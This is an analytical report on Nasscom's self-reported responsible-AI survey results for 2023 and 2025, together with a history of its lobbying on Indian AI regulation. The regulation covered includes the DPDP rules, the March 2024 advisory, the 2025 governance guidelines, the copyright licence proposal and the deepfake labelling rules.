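According to Mohanty, officials are watching how well self-regulation works and will introduce binding rules if it fails. To judge that, they need evidence of what companies do. Nasscom has provided some through surveys in October and November of 2023 and 2025. It asked senior executives to rate their own company's practices as "matured", "advancing" (formal steps taken), "exploring" (basic awareness but no formal strategy) or "lagging" (no practices in place). The 2025 figures in the table come from The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices*.

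| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives surveyed | 535 | 574 |
| "Matured", all companies | about 30% | 30% |
| Taking formal steps | about 30% | 45% |
| "Matured", large companies | 43% | 46% |
| "Matured", small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) | 28% | 20% |
| "Matured", start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| "Matured", banking, financial services and insurance | 38% | 35% |
| "Matured", technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
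| "Matured", healthcare | 21% | 18% |

The clearest change is the rise in companies taking formal steps, from about 30 to 45 per cent. The share with only basic awareness or no practices must have fallen from about 40 to 25 per cent. Each survey covered more than 500 executives, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a shift of that size, although the two samples may have differed in other ways.

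The share of "matured" companies hardly changed. It should have risen if many of the companies that were taking formal steps in 2023 had since matured. Perhaps those companies stalled, or perhaps executives judged more strictly as they learned more about AI. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

A change in the mix of companies could also hide a trend, because large companies rate themselves much higher. The 2023 sample had 206 large companies, 64 SMEs and 265 start-ups. Applying the 2025 rates to that mix gives about 28 per cent "matured", against 29 per cent in 2023. The calculation, which is the author's and not Nasscom's, suggests that maturity was flat or slightly down.

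The large fall among SMEs is uncertain because 28 per cent of 64 is only 18 companies. Even if Nasscom had picked the 64 companies at random, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. In 2023 Nasscom counted a company as an SME only if its yearly revenue was between Rs 100 crore and Rs 250 crore (1 billion to 2.5 billion rupees), which may be why it found so few. It classed all smaller companies as start-ups, regardless of age. The three-point changes among large companies and start-ups are also too small to mean much.

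In 2023 Nasscom recruited executives through a public call online and in person at its own events, rather than picking companies at random. People who go to Nasscom events or answer a call about responsible AI are probably more interested in the subject than the average executive, so the true level of maturity is likely to be lower than reported. Large companies also made up nearly two-fifths of the sample, far more than their share of Indian businesses.

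Self-rating is a more serious problem. An executive chose one of four descriptions, and nobody checked the answer. Only 55 per cent of the companies that called themselves "matured" in 2023 had an AI ethics board, and a company could choose that label without having read Nasscom's guidance. Executives also have a reason to overrate their own company, though if they did so equally in both years, the comparison over time would still be of some use.

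The figure people most often misread is 60 per cent. In 2023 coverage such as Computer Weekly's *India firms warm to responsible AI*, it was the share of all companies that were either "matured" or taking formal steps, a share that rose to 75 per cent in 2025. Nasscom also reported in 2025 that about 60 per cent of companies *confident of scaling AI responsibly* had mature practices, but such companies would be expected to rate their practices highly. Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist* reported this figure correctly, but the AI-drafted summary above the article applied it to all Indian companies, which doubled the true share.

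Executives surveyed in 2025 were most confident about data protection, yet 36 per cent named privacy violations among the AI problems they met most often. Only hallucinations, in which a model produces false information, were named more often, at 56 per cent. Asked about their biggest barrier, 43 per cent chose the lack of good data and a fifth chose regulatory uncertainty.

The share of "matured" companies with an ethics board rose to 65 per cent. Over the same period, the share of all executives who placed the main responsibility with top management or the board fell from 69 to 48 per cent. These figures give some support to Debjani Ghosh's worry about ethics boards without accountable chief executives.

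Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consultancy, gave a less favourable account. It surveyed senior executives in India and concluded that few companies matched their spending on AI with spending on security and governance. The firm sells cyber risk services, so it benefits from finding a gap, just as Nasscom benefits from finding progress. By September 2026, companies were limiting how much their AI systems could do alone because they feared rogue agents, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). Nearly half of the "matured" companies in the 2025 survey had thought their existing frameworks could handle such risks.

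## Nasscom's positions on government rules, 2020 to 2026

Nasscom's lobbying over AI began with data law, because models need data to learn from. The personal data bill of December 2019 would have put extra duties on "significant data fiduciaries", companies whose handling of personal data carries the most risk. Nasscom wanted the regulator to weigh all the criteria for that label together rather than one at a time, Business Standard reported. This would probably have reduced the number of companies given the label. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) complained that those companies would need permission for any new technology. The bill would also have let the government demand non-personal data, such as anonymised records, but Parliament left that power out of the DPDP Act in 2023. Nasscom later objected to limits on sending data abroad in the rules for applying the Act,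 which it said the industry "could not envisage" from reading the Act, according to The New Indian Express. The government kept the limits in the final rules of November 2025. The proposed Digital India Act, meant to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, has not become law. Nasscom's *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2024) reported that a parliamentary committee was still pressing MeitY to finish the bill, and India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) still presents the 2000 Act as the law that companies using AI must follow.

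Nasscom and DSCI sometimes make joint submissions. In November 2022 they responded to the telecom regulator, TRAI, which was considering rules for AI in its sector. Their first comment in *Feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) Consultation Paper* (2022) was about the breadth of TRAI's consultation. In July 2023 TRAI broadened its scope further and recommended a statutory authority for AI in every sector, which the government never created.

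### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report to the ministry within 15 days. About a week earlier, an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist had angered ministers.

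MeitY did not explain how to apply for permission or what test a model had to pass. Taken literally, the advisory covered every chatbot, since all of them make mistakes. Start-up founders and investors protested, and within days a minister said that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement.

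Nasscom's part in the reversal is hard to trace. On 27 February, three days before the advisory, it held a closed-door workshop for officials, including some from MeitY, on detecting malicious synthetic media and recording where content comes from. Its March mailer, sent between the two versions of the advisory, describes the workshop but does not mention the advisory. Nasscom may have objected in private, but the public pressure came from founders and investors, so the reversal is weak evidence of its influence.

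### The governance guidelines of 2025

MeitY set up a subcommittee on AI governance in November 2023 and published the subcommittee's draft report on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society. Sridhar (2025) thought several of the draft's recommendations might depart from the "light-touch" approach the government had promised.

Nasscom's main complaint was that the draft was already out of date. It pointed out in its *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2025) that the subcommittee had apparently finished its work in early 2024 and so missed a year of developments. It asked the government to support innovation and focus on "real and observable harms", and it opposed prescriptive frameworks. It also wanted India to build the capacity to handle new rules in important overseas markets, where many Nasscom members earn their money.

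DSCI filed separate comments and was somewhat more willing than Nasscom to accept regulation. DSCI's *Summary* of its comments cites the EU AI Act as an example of a risk-based approach and recommends stricter oversight of high-risk uses. Nasscom's summary does not mention the EU law. DSCI also raised the difficulty of erasing data from trained models, as Nasscom's Playbook had, and suggested technical remedies such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

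A new committee then wrote the final *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which MeitY released on 5 November. The table compares them with the two sets of comments.

| Issue | Comments on the January draft | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Form of regulation | Nasscom: avoid prescriptive frameworks | No separate AI law at this stage; enforce existing laws and amend them where necessary |
| High-risk uses | DSCI: stricter oversight | Possible extra duties for sensitive uses or to protect vulnerable groups |
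| Responsibility for harm | DSCI: take account of each party's role and the setting | Graded liability, based on function, risk and whether the company took due care |
| AI incidents | DSCI: voluntary reports, without punishment | A national database of incidents |

Nasscom welcomed the AI Governance Guidelines, calling them an "operationalisation" of the model that "the industry, led by Nasscom, has consistently proposed", according to The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025). It singled out the voluntary measures, graded liability and "non-punitive" system for incidents.

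The match between Nasscom's positions and government policy doesn't show that Nasscom shaped the policy, because officials already wanted self-regulation. NITI Aayog favoured it for low-risk uses in 2021, and MeitY's secretary was encouraging the industry to govern itself in 2023.

The committee was also more open to binding rules than Nasscom's praise suggests. It said a separate law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks", a position that could change if that assessment worsens. It expected regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures, and its long-term plan includes drafting new laws. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, says more bluntly that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". It lists human oversight in sensitive sectors and mandatory complaint procedures among the committee's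 recommendations.

### Copyright: a licence or an exception

Nasscom's clearest defeat came a month later, over copyright. In April 2025, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which handles copyright law, had formed a committee that included Nasscom members. It had to decide whether a company may copy books, songs and news articles to train a model without the copyright owners' permission.

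The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing, which lets each copyright owner negotiate terms or refuse. The technology side included Google, OpenAI, Meta, TCS, IAMAI and BSA, a lobby for global software companies. Most of those consulted on that side wanted a blanket text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that lets AI developers copy works for training without a licence. A small group wanted to let owners opt out.

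The majority of the committee rejected all of these options. In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), published on 8 December, it proposed a mandatory licence for every developer. The scheme would work as follows:

- A developer could train on any work to which it had lawful access, and no owner could withhold a work. The developer would still have to pay to get past a paywall, but after that it could train without permission.
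- Once it earned money from the AI system, it would pay a fixed percentage of the system's gross global revenue every year. A committee appointed by the government would set the rate and review it every three years, and companies or owners could challenge the rate in court.
- A non-profit body run by rights holders' associations would collect the money. It would divide it among societies for each type of work, such as music or books, according to what developers disclosed about their training data.
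- The societies would pay creators who had registered their works, whether or not they were members.

The committee named no rate, though it cited a case in which radio stations paid music owners 2 per cent of their advertising revenue. If the rate were 1 per cent, a start-up that earned Rs 5 crore (50 million rupees) a year from a chatbot would owe Rs 5 lakh (500,000 rupees). If half its training data were its own, it might owe half as much. It would pay nothing during training, which helps small companies, but it would have to pay even in a year when it made a loss, because the rate applies to revenue. Companies that had already trained commercial models on copyrighted works would have to pay too.

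Nasscom had dissented in a submission of 17 August 2025, which the committee annexed to its paper. Nasscom wanted an exception for both commercial and non-commercial mining if the developer had lawful access and acted in good faith. The exception would cover only training, so it would not protect a company whose chatbot later reproduced a whole article.

Owners could keep their works out of AI training data in two ways. A newspaper with a free website would add a machine-readable signal to its pages, instructing data-collection programs not to copy them. A publisher whose articles require a login would prohibit their use for training in its subscription terms. Nasscom was therefore asking for less than most technology companies had wanted, though its members who build AI would still have avoided the royalties.

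Nasscom called compulsory royalties a "tax on innovation", according to *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). It objected on technical, economic and enforcement grounds (Sharma, 2025, *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan*). The committee's reasoning gives the technical objection some support. The committee accepted that nobody can reliably measure how much one work contributes to a complex model, and chose a flat rate for that reason. Developers would therefore pay the same share of a model's worldwide revenue whether they trained it mostly on American websites or on Indian newspapers.

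### Who could use an opt-out

The majority replied that opt-outs help large publishers and leave small creators largely unprotected. A folk singer may never hear of the opt-out, and has no way to check whether a developer ignored it. Opting out also does little to stop a developer from collecting copies, such as lyrics that a fan posts on another website without the signal. This is a good argument, and Nasscom's two mechanisms do not solve these problems, since both depend on the owner controlling the place where the work appears.

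The committee added that opt-outs are largely useless unless developers fully disclose their training data, but it thought full disclosure would burden developers too much. Under its own scheme, developers provide only a summary of the kinds of data they used and where the data came from.

That scheme has some of the same weaknesses as an opt-out. Creators would receive royalties only if they registered, and a singer who doesn't know about opt-outs may not know about the register either. The societies could also share the money in ways that favour famous works. In one of the committee's examples, website traffic makes up 40 per cent of a work's score, and works in the top category receive 60 per cent of the money. Small creators who registered would receive some payment, which Nasscom's exception did not guarantee, but it might be very little.

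The majority also feared that too many owners would opt out and leave developers short of good data. Many large publishers could opt out while small creators fail to, but in that case the licence takes away the publishers' right to refuse, partly for the developers' benefit. A newspaper hoping to sell its archive to one AI company would probably prefer Nasscom's plan, while a songwriter with no bargaining power would probably do better with the royalty.

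MeitY sided with the majority, saying in a note annexed to the paper that the licence could meet its aims for both innovation and creative work. It asked for a minimum revenue below which companies would owe nothing, but the majority refused because a company with low revenue would owe only a small royalty anyway. MeitY's support for the licence must have disappointed Nasscom, which had praised the ministry's Guidelines a month earlier. The Guidelines had said that copyright law might need to change to allow large-scale training while protecting copyright owners, a description that fits a compulsory licence and an exception equally well.

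Nasscom's plan had some support outside the industry. *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), the think tank Takshashila's response to the committee, also recommended an exception with an opt-out for publicly accessible data, and ordinary commercial licences for other data. Takshashila thought the compulsory licence would hold back innovation and fail creators.

### The court ruling and the stalled proposal

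The Delhi High Court then weakened the case for the licence. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop using the news agency ANI's articles while ANI's lawsuit continues. He provisionally found that OpenAI's training was fair dealing under the Copyright Act and did not infringe. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the decision as India's first on whether such training infringes copyright.

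Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Justice Bansal also thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from many sources. This is an argument against the content industry's voluntary licences, but it is weaker against the committee's plan, which would give developers a single licence from a single body. If the ruling's view of fair dealing survives a full trial, developers would have less need of any exception, and Parliament would be imposing a charge on something already legal. The ruling is provisional and concerns one agency's articles, so other copyright owners could still win.

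The government has not turned the proposal into law, so Nasscom has avoided the royalty for now, though it did not win the argument in the committee. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 on who owns the output of AI systems and who is liable when it infringes. In October the paper was still not ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

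### Labels for synthetic media

In October 2025, while the copyright committee was at work, MeitY proposed binding rules on "synthetically generated information", the legal term for AI-made or AI-altered content, including deepfakes. The rules would have required visible labels to cover at least 10 per cent of an image or video, and audio labels to cover the first 10 per cent of a clip. Large social media platforms would also have had to ask users whether their posts were synthetic and check the answers.

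The 10 per cent rule treated a harmless product picture much like a fake video of a politician. It would have required a ten-minute audiobook extract to begin with a one-minute warning. DSCI asked for duties graded by risk, with the strictest for content likely to deceive or injure people. This was consistent with its comments on the January draft. IAMAI and BSA also wanted narrower duties than MeitY had proposed. The industry bodies agreed more closely on this than on copyright, where Nasscom had accepted an opt-out that most technology companies did not want.

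MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The ministry dropped the 10 per cent measure but still required prominent labels and, where technically feasible, embedded information about a file's origin. It also exempted routine editing, such as adjusting the colours of a photograph. These changes addressed part of the industry's criticism.

The final rules were tougher in another respect, giving platforms three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content after an official order. That leaves little time to check whether an order is valid, and a small platform without staff on duty at night would find the deadline especially hard to meet. The labelling rules also show that the government's preference for voluntary measures has limits. Three months after releasing Guidelines that relied on such measures, MeitY made labels compulsory to address the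 AI harm that worried politicians most.

### The draft amendment of March 2026

MeitY proposed another change to the same rules in March 2026. Draft rule 3(4) would require online platforms to comply with the ministry's advisories and guidelines as part of their legal duties. A platform that failed in those duties could lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

MeitY wrote its advisory of 1 March 2024 without a public consultation and withdrew it two weeks later. If rule 3(4) had been in force, a platform that waited to see whether the ministry would withdraw the advisory would have risked losing its legal protection.

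Nasscom and digital rights groups raised similar objections to the rule, although they usually want different things. Companies fear sudden and costly duties, while rights groups fear that officials will use informal letters to suppress lawful speech. Both have reason to insist that the ministry make binding rules through the proper procedure. Nasscom can raise this objection and still support regulation, since a company can accept strict rules and still want to know them in advance.

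On 8 October 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper from MeitY within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Nasscom had criticised the January 2025 draft for missing a year of such developments, so it has little basis for objecting that the ministry is now considering them.
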